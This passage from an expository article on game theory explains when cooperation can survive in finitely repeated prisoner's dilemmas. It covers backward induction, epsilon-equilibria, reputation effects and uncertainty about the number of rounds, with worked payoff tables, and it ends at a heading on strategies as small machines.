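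Critics concentrated on the moves that nobody reaches, so Aumann later gave a proof for the centipede that doesn't rely on them. It assumes only common knowledge, at the start, that the players will choose rationally at the moves they actually get to make. Suppose the last move that play could reach is move 3. Bob then knows at move 2 that Ann will stop next, so passing would give him 3, while stopping would give him 4. He would stop, so play can't reach move 3 after all. The same contradiction arises for any move except the first. The proof is similar to the one for Nash equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, which also considers the last time that somebody cooperates and shows that it should not have happened. Aumann acknowledged that this weaker assumption does not yield backward induction in every game of perfect information.

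Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, apparently contradicting the 1995 theorem. According to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, both results are correct because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the statement "if play reached this move, the player would choose rationally there" differently. Roughly, Aumann holds the players' beliefs about each other fixed while they imagine reaching the move, whereas Stalnaker lets them revise those beliefs based on how they got there. Binmore has since moved some way towards Aumann, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if one suitably reinterprets "knowledge".

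So the disagreement is mostly about what kind of confidence the players have in each other's rationality. Backward induction works if each player is sure that the other will be rational from now on, whatever the other has done so far. Confidence based on evidence is weaker, and it is hard to see how people could have any other kind. A surprising move can shake it, which gives a player in a long prisoner's dilemma some reason to try cooperating early and see how the partner responds.

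The dispute doesn't affect the proof about Nash equilibria, which doesn't depend on what a player would conclude from a surprise. But the proof makes the strong assumption that each player correctly anticipates the other's whole plan. Two strangers starting a hundred-round match may have no basis for doing so, and in that case they can't use the proof to decide how to play.

### Games in which the end still matters

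Cooperation can survive a known last round in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the last round has only one equilibrium, so players cannot make its outcome depend on how they behaved earlier. If the stage game has several equilibria, they can agree to finish with a good one after good behaviour and a bad one otherwise. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) uses this to prove a folk theorem. Under weak conditions, if the match is long enough, players can get an average payoff close to any feasible, individually rational one in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The main condition is that every player gets more in some equilibria of the stage game than in others.

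We can illustrate this by adding a third action, "hold", to the standard example. Each player gets 0.5 if both hold and 0 if only one does.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row holds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the single round, because neither player can do better than 0 against a defector. Mutual holding is another equilibrium, since a player who switches to anything else gets 0 instead of 0.5. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player can still gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator.

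Suppose the players agree to cooperate until three rounds remain and then hold. If either deviates during the cooperative rounds, both defect for the rest of the match. Defecting is most tempting in the last cooperative round, because the punishment is then shortest. A player who defects in that round gains 1 but gets 0 instead of 0.5 in each of the last three rounds, so she loses 1.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off. With only two rounds of holding, she would break even. If she defected earlier, she would also lose the remaining rounds of cooperation. Neither player can gain by deviating in the last three rounds, because holding is a best reply to holding. The threat to defect is also credible, since defecting is a best reply to defecting.

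The agreement is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every known T of four rounds or more. Each player earns T − 3 from cooperating and 1.5 from holding, or 1 − 1.5/T per round. That is 0.85 for ten rounds, 0.985 for a hundred, and practically 1 for a million. The closing phase doesn't have to grow with the match, so its effect on the average shrinks as T increases. In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibria of a long match with a known end approach those of an endless one.

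*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith 1995) shows exactly how far the method extends. It can work even if only one player starts with two different equilibrium payoffs. The others can get her to choose an action she dislikes shortly before the end by making the better payoff depend on it. Her action changes the game the others face, which may give one of them two equilibrium payoffs as well. In Smith's three-player example, the first player has two equilibrium payoffs at any length, another has them from five rounds on, and the last only from 19 rounds on. The folk theorem holds if every player eventually has two equilibrium payoffs. Otherwise, the players who never do get their one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for every T. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player has two equilibrium payoffs to start with,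 so both always get 0.

Nash equilibria can sustain cooperation under weaker conditions than subgame-perfect equilibria, because the threats behind them need not be credible. If a stage game's only equilibrium gives a player more than the lowest payoff her partner can force on her, the partner can threaten to force that lower payoff on her near the end. This threat is not available in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already gives each player the lowest payoff the other can force.

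Agreements like the one in the worked example can fail if the players are able to renegotiate. Suppose Row defects, and the agreement then requires both players to defect until the end. Both would rather forgive her and hold, which would earn each of them 0.5 a round instead of nothing. If they expect always to talk their way out of a punishment that hurts them both, the threat no longer deters Row and cooperation breaks down. They are then left with holding in every round, for an average of 0.5. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied equilibria that are immune to this problem. They found that as the match gets longer, the payoffs from such equilibria converge either to a single point or to a connected set of efficient outcomes, in which neither player can gain without the other losing. A punishment is easier to sustain if it benefits the injured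 player, who then has no reason to call it off.

Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat every repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an end-game, and ask whether the end-game contains a large enough threat to sustain cooperation. The last three rounds provide that threat in the worked example, and the rest of the match provides it when the ending is random.

They also show that an endless game may not contain a round from which cooperation unravels. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0 and being exploited −3, and that the chance of another round starts near 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. If exploiting a cooperator pays 5, then g = 1.5 and cooperation requires a chance of at least 0.6. However slowly the chance falls, it eventually drops below 0.6, and cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round, even though no round is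 known to be the last. If exploiting a cooperator pays 4, then g = 1 and cooperation requires a chance of at least 0.5, which the chance always exceeds. If the chance also falls slowly enough, the players can sustain every payoff that the folk theorem allows.

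## How many rounds are enough when players accept a near-best reply

If players insist on exact best replies, no number of rounds sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Two looser standards give definite numbers. The first compares only what fixed strategies earn in a finite match and in an endless one. The second also takes account of incentives, but lets players pass up gains smaller than some amount ε. Because ε depends on the payoff units, the amounts below use the standard example's original points of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

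### Cutting off an endless game

In a game with discount factor δ, the weights of all the rounds add up to 1/(1 − δ), and those after round T add up to δ^T/(1 − δ). Cutting the game off after T rounds therefore discards a share δ^T of the total weight. To keep this share at or below 1 percent, T must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(δ).

| δ | Expected rounds | Rounds for a 1% error | Rounds for a 0.1% error |
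|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 113 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 688 |

To keep the error to 1 percent, a fixed-length match needs about four and a half times the expected number of rounds in a random-ending match. If it is only as long as the average random-ending match, it leaves out more than a third of the total weight on payoffs.

Payoffs in a round lie between 0 and 5, so for any pair of strategies, discarding 1 percent of the weight changes a player's weighted average by at most 0.05 points. Without discounting, no single number of rounds T is enough for every pair. When tit-for-tat plays a partner who always defects, it averages 1 − 1/T a round and the partner averages 1 + 4/T, so after 400 rounds both are within 0.01 of their endless average of 1. But if two players cooperate for 10,000 rounds and then always defect, they average 3 over the first 10,000 rounds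 and 1 in the endless match.

Programmers use this kind of approximation when they limit the length of episodes for training learning agents. It works for estimating the payoffs of given strategies, but not for judging the incentives to play them. Suppose two players with δ = 0.9 use grim trigger. Each earns 30 points over an endless match and about 29.7 over the first 44 rounds. In the endless match, a player who defects in round 44 gains 2 points at once but loses 2 in every later round, for a net loss of 16 points when valued at round 44. If the game stops after round 44, she gains the 2 points and loses nothing. Discounted back to round 1, the effect of defecting changes from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.02. Both amounts are tiny compared with 30, but even a gain that small is enough for cooperation to unravel.

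### A gain of two points

Roy Radner proposed that players might ignore gains this small. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), he studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and accept near-best replies. In his ε-equilibrium, no player can raise her average payoff by more than ε a round by changing strategy. The equilibrium is "perfect" if this remains true after every history.

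Suppose two players use grim trigger to the end of a match with a known T and no discounting. A player who defects in the last round gains 2 points. Defecting one round earlier gains 2 and then loses 2, and defecting before that loses more than it gains. The best deviation therefore gains an average of 2/T a round, which is 0.1 for 20 rounds, 0.01 for 200 and 0.001 for 2,000. In general, if players accept any reply within ε a round of the best one, T must be at least (temptation − reward)/ε for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. Grim trigger's punishment is an exact best reply, so the equilibrium is also perfect.

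If ε is below 1/T, cooperation disappears again, at least among players who don't randomise, because whoever cooperates last could gain at least 1 point by defecting.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a stronger argument for cooperating from a paper that Radner published in 1986. It concerns threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates conditionally until some chosen round and then defects. A player who knew when her partner would stop cooperating would stop one round sooner, but she usually has to guess. Here are her totals in a match of 100 rounds:

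| Last round in which partner is willing to cooperate | Best possible total | Cooperating conditionally through round 99 | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 50 | 202 | 199 | 104 |
| 90 | 282 | 279 | 104 |
| 99 | 300 | 298 | 104 |
| 100 | 302 | 302 | 104 |

By waiting until the last round to defect, she loses at most 3 points compared with the best reply, or 3/T a round. She loses 2 by missing the chance to exploit her partner once, and 1 when he exploits her once. If she stops cooperating too early, she loses 2 points for every round of cooperation she could still have had. A player who is unsure of her partner's plan therefore risks much less by waiting than by defecting early. She also still defects in round 100, so she keeps the one gain that is certain.

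### Measuring the gain at the moment of choice

The 2/T calculation spreads a gain in the last round over all T rounds. But a player who has cooperated throughout enters round 200 with 597 points that her last move can't change, so she is choosing only between 3 more points and 5.

Radner also defined a version in which players average their payoffs over only the current and remaining rounds (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003, *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*). Under this measure, a player who cooperates in the last round gives up the full 2 points, so players must switch to defection earlier. If m rounds of defection follow the last cooperative round, a player who defects in that round gains an average of 2/(m + 1) over that round and the m that follow. To keep this gain from exceeding ε = 0.1, m must be at least 19.

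The 19 rounds of defection at the end don't depend on the total number of rounds, T, so players can cooperate in 81 rounds out of 100, 981 out of 1,000 and 9,981 out of 10,000. Their average payoff is 3 − 38/T, which approaches the 3 points of endless cooperation as T grows. Each player could still gain 2 points by defecting one round before the planned switch, but over 20 rounds that is only 0.1 a round, which she is willing to forgo, so neither defects early and cooperation doesn't unravel.

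Mailath and colleagues use a stricter measure, which they illustrate with a discounted prisoner's dilemma. They count a player's whole gain from the round in which she deviates, without discounting it back to round 1. In the standard example with δ = 0.9, defecting in the last round of 30 gains less than 0.1 points when discounted to round 1, so playing grim trigger to the end is a near-equilibrium at ε = 0.1. But the gain is 2 points when the player makes the choice, however long the match is. Under the stricter measure, players who pass up only gains below 1 point and don't randomise defect in every round.

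This stricter measure is useful because a payoff table may be slightly wrong. If the true payoffs differ a little from those in the table, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the true game is a near-equilibrium of the table when players measure gains at the moment of choice. The converse holds for strategies without randomising. Making cooperation a best reply in the last round of the standard example would require raising the reward from 3 to 4 and cutting the temptation from 5 to 4, and the game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Small errors in the payoffs therefore can't explain cooperation to the end, however long the match.

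### How near-equilibria link finite and endless games

Fudenberg and Levine (1983), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria of Finite- and Infinite-Horizon Games*, proved that a strategy pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game exactly when it is the limit of perfect ε-equilibria of finite matches, as the number of rounds T grows without limit and ε shrinks to 0. Players measure their gains from the start of the match, and the result requires that distant rounds count for little, as they do if players discount and payoffs are bounded.

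One direction of the proof uses the truncation error. If any equilibrium of the endless game is cut off after T rounds, a deviation that gained nothing before can gain now only because the cut has removed its later consequences. In the standard example, those consequences are worth at most 5δ^T as a weighted average, so the shortened strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 5δ^T. For δ = 0.9 and T = 44, that is just under 0.05.

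Conversely, if near-equilibria of longer and longer matches approach a strategy pair as ε shrinks to 0, that pair is an equilibrium of the endless game. Otherwise, some player could gain a fixed amount by deviating in the endless game, and almost as much in a long enough finite match, because the missing rounds count for so little. But her possible gain in the finite matches is at most ε, so it shrinks to 0 too.

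Fudenberg and Levine (1986), in *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, extended the idea beyond time limits. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies. Such games include a finite match, which leaves out plans for later rounds, and a market where firms must set prices in whole cents.

Under these results, finite games approximate endless ones only if T grows fast enough as ε shrinks. Mailath and colleagues show that in a match of fixed length, once ε is small enough, the near-equilibria in which players don't randomise are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, players in these equilibria always defect. The 1983 theorem, they also note, fails if players measure gains at the moment of choice, because a small ε then rules out cooperation in a match of any finite length.

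The theorem helps explain why removing a time limit greatly changes some games but not others. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and there is a single subgame-perfect equilibrium with or without a limit on the number of offers. As the game gets longer and ε shrinks, the near-equilibria of the bargaining game converge on that one outcome, while the repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players still has many near-equilibrium outcomes.

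The condition that distant rounds count for little can fail if the stakes grow. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, two players decide each round whether to take a surplus, which grows just fast enough to offset discounting. If one player takes it alone, she gets half and the other gets nothing. If both take it in the same round, they lose 1 of it and split the rest. In every Nash equilibrium, both take it immediately. But if δ = 0.9 and they plan to wait 44 rounds, taking the surplus one round early would gain a player 0.45 at the time, which is worth about 0.005 at the start. With a long enough wait, the gain falls below any ε, even though no exact equilibrium of the endless game involves waiting.

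### Would players pass up the gain?

A player may accept a near-best reply because finding the best one takes effort. She would have to work out when her partner will stop cooperating, and she might reasonably not bother for a few points. This justifies cooperating in the middle of a match better than in the last round, where she needs no calculation to see that 5 points are better than 3.

An average can also make a large sacrifice look small. In a match of a million rounds, a player who ignores 0.01 points a round might give up 10,000 points in total. Benoît and Krishna therefore limit the total as well, and prove that players who tolerate some fixed total sacrifice, regardless of the match's length, can sustain any payoffs the folk theorem allows if the match is long enough. In the standard example, tolerating a total sacrifice of 2 points is enough to sustain steady cooperation in a match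 of any length. They acknowledge that even a fixed total may be large compared with what a player can still earn near the end.

The sacrifice can be much smaller if players can choose how much to cooperate. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their combined output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. As a cartel, each would produce 3 and earn 18. If both produce 3.9 in the last round, each earns 16.38 and could gain only 0.0225 by switching to its best reply. A firm that cheats one round earlier can expect to lose the extra 0.38, which is enough to hold both to 3.59 in that round. The threat of losing both rounds' extra profits then holds them to 3.14 in the round before that. In the fourth round from the end and all earlier rounds, they can keep to the cartel output of 3.

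The firms pass up a gain only in the last round. Benoît and Krishna, who credit the result to Chou and Geanakoplos, show that any positive tolerance is enough in games of this kind. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can't start with a small step, because they have only two moves.

Whether ε stays small when the stakes are high depends on why players tolerate it. Suppose each point is worth a dollar and a player ignores anything under a cent a round. She would cooperate to the end of a 200-round match. If each point were worth $10,000 and her tolerance stayed the same, the match would have to last two million rounds to keep her cooperating to the end. If her tolerance rose in proportion to the stakes, 200 rounds would still be enough, but she would have to pass up $20,000 in the last round, which is hard to explain by inattention or the effort of calculating.

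Dividing a fixed total payoff into more rounds shrinks the gain from defecting in the last round, while adding rounds of the same size does not. Suppose cooperating in a single large exchange is worth 3,000 points to each player, and defecting on a cooperator gains 2,000 more. If the players split the exchange into 1,000 equal rounds, defecting in the last round gains a player only 2 points, even as judged when that round arrives. Friedman and Oprea apply the same idea to a match of fixed duration. The faster players can react to a defection, the less either can gain from it, so a short match with quick reactions can work like a long one.

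Even with a generous ε, always defecting remains an equilibrium, as do many other patterns of play. Friedman and Oprea narrowed these down by assuming that players start by cooperating and then use threshold strategies. Their predictions were close to their laboratory results, though they acknowledge that they don't fully justify these assumptions.

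## Small doubts about the partner or the number of rounds

Players who always choose exact best replies can still cooperate for most of a long finite match if they are slightly unsure what kind of player the partner is or how many rounds there will be. Either doubt removes some of the common knowledge that backward induction needs. The payoffs below are again rescaled to 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector.

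### A partner who might be playing tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments cooperate for a while even when they know which round is last. In the model, both players know the number of rounds, T, but Column thinks there is a small probability p that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row, like Column, maximises her own total payoff.

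Suppose T is 100 and Column expects a self-interested Row to defect from the start. If she cooperates in round 1 instead, he concludes that she plays tit-for-tat, and his best reply is to cooperate through round 99 and defect in round 100. She can then cooperate through round 98 and exploit him in round 99, for a total of about 100 points, whereas defecting from the start would earn her at most 2. A self-interested Row would therefore rather imitate tit-for-tat, so Column can't expect her to defect in round 1.

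Row's reputation is the probability that Column currently assigns to her being a tit-for-tat player. He revises it by Bayes' rule. Let q be this probability before a round in which tit-for-tat would cooperate, and let r be the chance that a self-interested Row would cooperate too. If he sees her cooperate, the new probability is

q / (q + (1 − q)r).

If a self-interested Row is certain to cooperate, r is 1 and Column learns nothing when she does. If she would cooperate only half the time, cooperating raises a reputation of 0.01 to about 0.02, and cooperating in another such round raises it to about 0.04. A single defection that tit-for-tat would not have made reduces her reputation to 0 permanently.

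Kreps and colleagues look for sequential equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best reply from every point onwards, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Because the last rounds are very complicated, they don't solve for such an equilibrium in full, but prove in five steps that defection can't spread far back from the end.

1. Once it is common knowledge that Row is self-interested, backward induction applies and both players defect for the rest of the match, for 0 each.
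2. If Column defects, a self-interested Row defects in the next round. Tit-for-tat would do the same, so cooperating would expose her, and she would give up points now for nothing later.
3. Column can guarantee himself a minimum. Suppose n rounds remain and he cooperated in the last one. He can go on cooperating until Row defects, and then defect for good. That earns n against tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.5 against a self-interested Row, so he can expect at least qn − 0.5. If he defected in the last round, he can cooperate once to make up for it, and the minimum is q(n − 1) − 1.
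4. A player who uses tit-for-tat never finishes more than 2.5 points behind her partner, the cost of being exploited once. By imitating tit-for-tat, a self-interested Row can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 3.5.
5. Suppose Column has just cooperated. If Row defects now, she gets at most 2, and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets at worst −0.5 now and at least q(n − 2) − 3.5 later. Cooperating is better whenever n is more than 2 + 6/q.

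A self-interested Row therefore plays exactly as tit-for-tat would while more than 2 + 6/p rounds remain, and her reputation stays at p. If p = 0.01, she does this until 602 rounds are left. This threshold doesn't depend on T, so a longer match only adds rounds in which she imitates tit-for-tat.

Column could still defect now and then during this time, since tit-for-tat lets him make up for it, but he loses at least half a point each time, which limits how often he will do it. Kreps and colleagues show that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on T. In the standard example with p = 0.01, the limit is a little over 3,000. Nobody defects until 603 rounds are left if we exclude equilibria that are worse for one player and no better for the other than some alternative.

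They point out that these bounds are loose. With a temptation of 1.5 and a sucker's payoff of −1, a Column player certain of facing tit-for-tat would defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds.

### How long the final phase lasts

A simpler bound follows from a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin in which each player is uncertain about the other. Each is a grim-trigger player with probability p and self-interested otherwise. After any defection, both defect until the end.

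Suppose n rounds remain and nobody has defected. A self-interested player who defects now gets at most 1 + g, and 0 from then on. If she plays grim trigger instead, she earns n against a grim-trigger partner. Against anyone else, the worst that can happen is that he defects at once and she loses ℓ. Cooperating is therefore better if

pn − (1 − p)ℓ > 1 + g, or n > (1 + g + ℓ)/p − ℓ.

In the standard example with p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 249.5. Self-interested players cooperate whenever 250 or more rounds remain, so they cooperate in at least 750 rounds of a 1,000-round game and 9,750 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

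This calculation is pessimistic, because it assumes that a self-interested partner will defect immediately. In this version of the game it is possible to solve for the last rounds exactly. Self-interested players can't all start defecting in the same round. If that round is close to the end, each does better to defect one round earlier, while the partner is still sure to cooperate. If it is a long way from the end, each does better to go on cooperating, in case the partner is a grim-trigger player. Nor can they all cooperate to the end. In one equilibrium they choose at random in the closing rounds, with probabilities that leave each of them indifferent. Here is that equilibrium for p = 0.01, as long as neither player has defected:

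| Rounds left, including this one | Belief that the partner is a grim-trigger player | Chance that the partner cooperates in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 9 | 2% | 75% |
| 7 | 5% | 68% |
| 5 | 11% | 65% |
| 3 | 26% | 65% |
| 2 | 41% | 64% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |

With two rounds left, for example, defecting earns 2 × 0.64, or about 1.27. Cooperating earns 1 now and an expected 2 × 0.64 in the last round if the partner cooperates, but −0.5 if he defects, so its average is also about 1.27. Two self-interested players always cooperate until 11 rounds are left. After that, cooperation rarely lasts long, and in about three matches in four it breaks down in the tenth round from the end. A player who continues to cooperate seems increasingly likely to be a grim-trigger player, because many of the imitators have already defected.

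The table below compares the number of final rounds in which each calculation allows defection.

| p | Bound from Kreps and colleagues | Simple grim-trigger bound | Solved equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 603 | 250 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 6,003 | 2,500 | 16 |

The smaller the doubt, the longer a match must be to sustain cooperation. For a doubt ten times smaller, the bounds require a match ten times longer, but the solved equilibrium requires only five or six more rounds, because a reputation grows by a roughly constant factor with each round it survives. With p = 0.01, a match of 100 rounds is too short for either bound to guarantee any cooperation, yet it has an equilibrium with 89 rounds of certain cooperation.

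Doubt of this kind can also rule out always defecting as an equilibrium, whereas it remains one when no round is known to be the last, however patient the players are. Suppose that one partner in a hundred plays grim trigger and the rest are self-interested and always defect. A self-interested player could cooperate once to see which kind she has met. In a match of n rounds, this test would lower her total by 0.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and raise it from 2 to n + 1 in the remaining case. With 51 rounds or more, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so always defecting is not an equilibrium for self-interested players.

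### Doubts about what the partner knows

Column may cooperate even when he himself has no doubt that Row is self-interested. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Row is almost certainly self-interested and Column almost certainly knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him. He isn't fooled, but he cooperates as though he were, because that serves him too. They then consider a case in which Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that she knows this. The same behaviour follows, and one can keep adding layers of this kind. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that Row is self-interested.

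It is odd to suspect a partner of playing tit-for-tat, since no single-round payoffs would make someone behave that way. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask whether an ordinary doubt about payoffs is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player sees a small probability that the other enjoys mutual cooperation so much that he would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Then there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds.

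That result is weaker than the one for tit-for-tat in two ways. First, each player must have doubts about the other. If everyone knows that Row would exploit a cooperator, she will defect in the last round whatever has happened. Column then has no reason to cooperate in that round, even if he enjoys mutual cooperation, and the same reasoning leads both to defect in every earlier round. Second, even when both have doubts, cooperation is possible but not assured. Two people who enjoy mutual cooperation will still defect if each expects the other to, since nobody enjoys being exploited.

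### Types for almost any outcome

Economists call the possible kinds of player "types". Fudenberg and Maskin let the theorist choose the unusual type. For any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than mutual defection, the theorist can choose a type who follows a pattern of play with those averages and defects for ever once anyone departs from it. However small the probability of this type, a long enough match has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs close to the chosen ones.

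The proof is the same as for grim trigger above, and it also works for very unequal agreements. Suppose the unusual types follow the earlier agreement, in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates only in every other round. Row now stands to lose only a quarter as much per round if the agreement breaks down, so with p = 0.01 the bound rises from 250 rounds to about 1,000. Until then, a self-interested Row tolerates being exploited half the time.

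Their more general main theorem covers every two-player game and includes payoffs below those of any single-round equilibrium. For most of the match, the players use strategies that would work in an endless game, punishing a departure for a limited number of rounds and then returning to the agreed pattern. A short transitional phase follows, and then a closing phase in which an unusual type punishes a partner who departed during the transition. These last two phases do not get longer as the match does. The theorem adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason as in the endless game.

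The general theorem also depends on how players interpret unexpected moves. In the transitional phase, a player who sees one must take it as a sign that the partner is the unusual type. The theorem is false if she takes it as proof that he is an ordinary one. David Kreps objected that ordinary types seem more likely than unusual ones to depart from a pattern that the unusual types like. Fudenberg and Maskin replied with a version in which unusual types occasionally move at random during that phase, so that a departure does reveal them.

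If almost any outcome has some type that supports it, the theory seems to predict very little. Doubt about the partner had been attractive partly because, in the early examples, it appeared to allow fewer outcomes than the endless game. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the type, while keeping its probability as small as one likes, brings back the endless game's entire set of equilibria. The many outcomes of the folk theorem are therefore still possible, and which of them the theory predicts depends on the type assumed.

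They answer that some types are more plausible than others, so one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking what sort of person it requires. Kreps and colleagues defend tit-for-tat in this way, as a simple and natural rule that had won Axelrod's tournament. It is harder to imagine many people who insist on exploiting a partner in exactly every other round. The theory therefore needs outside evidence about which types exist and how common they are. Andreoni and Miller looked for such evidence in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by testing the reputation model directly on people.

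### Players who know the length only approximately

Doubt about T can support cooperation even if each player is certain that the other is self-interested. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that an extremely small departure from common knowledge of T is enough for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. More generally, when any single-round game is repeated a finite number of times, such a departure allows subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs close to any feasible, individually rational payoffs.

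The departure is small in three senses. The players always know T to within a fixed number of rounds, K. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is about εT layers deep. Finally, T differs from its expected value by an exponentially small amount. With a thousand rounds and ε = 0.01, for example, there is a 99% chance that the players know T exactly, both know that they both know it, and so on for about ten layers. But backward induction from round 1,000 to round 1 needs hundreds of layers. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, an earlier version, assumes the players know T to within one round, but its result covers only Nash equilibria.

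The design of *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* shows how this can work with much cruder information. Each player receives a number of rounds but doesn't know whether it is the true number or five too low. Suppose Row receives 100. Either the match lasts 100 rounds and Column received 95, or it lasts 105 and Column received 105.

Suppose each player cooperates up to and including the round they were given. If the match continues, they know it will end five rounds later, so they keep cooperating until the last round and defect there. If either player defects earlier, both defect from then on.

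Row's hardest decision comes in round 100. If the match ends there, Column knows it and defects, and she loses 0.5 by cooperating. If it lasts until round 105, he will cooperate throughout. She earns 1 in each of the five rounds from 100 to 104 and 2 by defecting in round 105, for a total of 7. If she defects in round 100 instead, she gets 0 in the short match and 2 in the long one. When both lengths are equally likely, cooperating in round 100 earns her an average of 3.25, and defecting earns her an average of 1. She should cooperate if the chance of the longer match is at least one in eleven.

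If the match reaches round 101, Row knows exactly when it will end. She still cooperates until round 104, because Column doesn't know and will cooperate in round 105 if she has given him no reason to stop. Both therefore cooperate until the second-last round of every match. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, as Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) found in *Time to Defect* for an earlier version of the design.

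Row knows from the start that the match can't go beyond round 105. But Column may have received 105, in which case he thinks it might last until 110. He would also think that Row might have received 110 and so be allowing for 115. Backward induction can't start because, although each player knows an upper limit, there is no limit that both know, both know that both know, and so on.

### Private deadlines

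Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies a more natural source of such doubt. Two colleagues work together until one of them leaves, and each knows her own leaving date but not the other's. A player who helps loses P and gives her partner R, which is larger. The leaving dates are drawn independently, and each player has the same chance δ of staying after every round. If neither player knew either date, the game would have an ordinary random ending, continuing after each round with probability δ².

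Suppose that each player helps until her own last round, as long as nobody has stopped helping before. A player with one round left after this one risks only that round's help if she stops now. But her partner probably leaves later, and so will help her in her last round if she helps him now. Salmi shows that this plan is an equilibrium exactly when δ² is at least P/R. Grim trigger requires the same condition when nobody knows any deadlines, so private knowledge of one's own deadline does not make cooperation harder to sustain. If both deadlines were public, cooperation would unravel.

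Cooperation is harder to sustain if the two players are likely to leave at the same time. Suppose their leaving dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent, and that help gives the receiver twice what the helper loses. The simple plan then fails for every δ once α reaches one third, because a player near her last round expects her partner to be near his too. Salmi proves that for any α below 1 the players can still do nearly as well as if they always cooperated, if matches are long enough on average. To do so, they have to choose at random as the end approaches, which makes a partner who keeps helping seem less and less likely to have the same deadline.

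In a variant, the employer's bankruptcy ends the collaboration, and each colleague learns the date in advance with high probability. A colleague who hasn't heard keeps helping to the end, as a grim-trigger player would, and one who has heard can imitate a colleague who hasn't. If each hears with probability 0.99 and the recipient of help again gains twice what the helper loses, Salmi's conditions confine the risk of defection to the last 13 rounds. She concludes that a firm facing a reorganisation may preserve more teamwork by telling its employees one at a time than by announcing the news to everyone.

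The argument requires a real chance, right up to a player's last round, that the partner expects to stay longer. Salmi suspects that cooperation would end early if leaving dates became increasingly synchronised.

### A limit that everyone knows

A public upper limit on T brings the unravelling back, even if the limit is far higher than any match is likely to reach. Suppose the organiser who hands out the numbers in the example above also announces that no match will exceed 1,000 rounds. In round 999 a player may not know whether there will be another round, but she knows that both players would defect in it, and the induction runs back to round 1. Row, who received 100 and knows that her match will end well before the limit, must still defect in round 1.

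A random ending with a cap has the same weakness. At δ = 0.99, only one match in 23,000 would reach round 1,000. But exact maximisers with common knowledge of rationality defect from the first round if they know that the organiser will stop every match there.

The cap matters only because the players have no doubts and act on even the smallest gain. If both used grim trigger up to the cap, the most either could gain by changing her plan would be 1 point in the last permitted round, which is worth about 0.00004 points when the match begins. Players who ignore gains that small when choosing their plans can treat the capped match as an endless one.

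## Limits on memory, computation and available strategies

Cooperation can also survive among players who maximise exactly, know T and have no doubts about each other, provided that they can't use every possible strategy. A match of T rounds has 2^(2^T − 1) strategies, even if we count only those that depend solely on the partner's past moves. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for a hundred rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. No person or computer chooses from such a list, so economists and computer scientists have studied players limited to a shorter one.

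### Strategies as small machines

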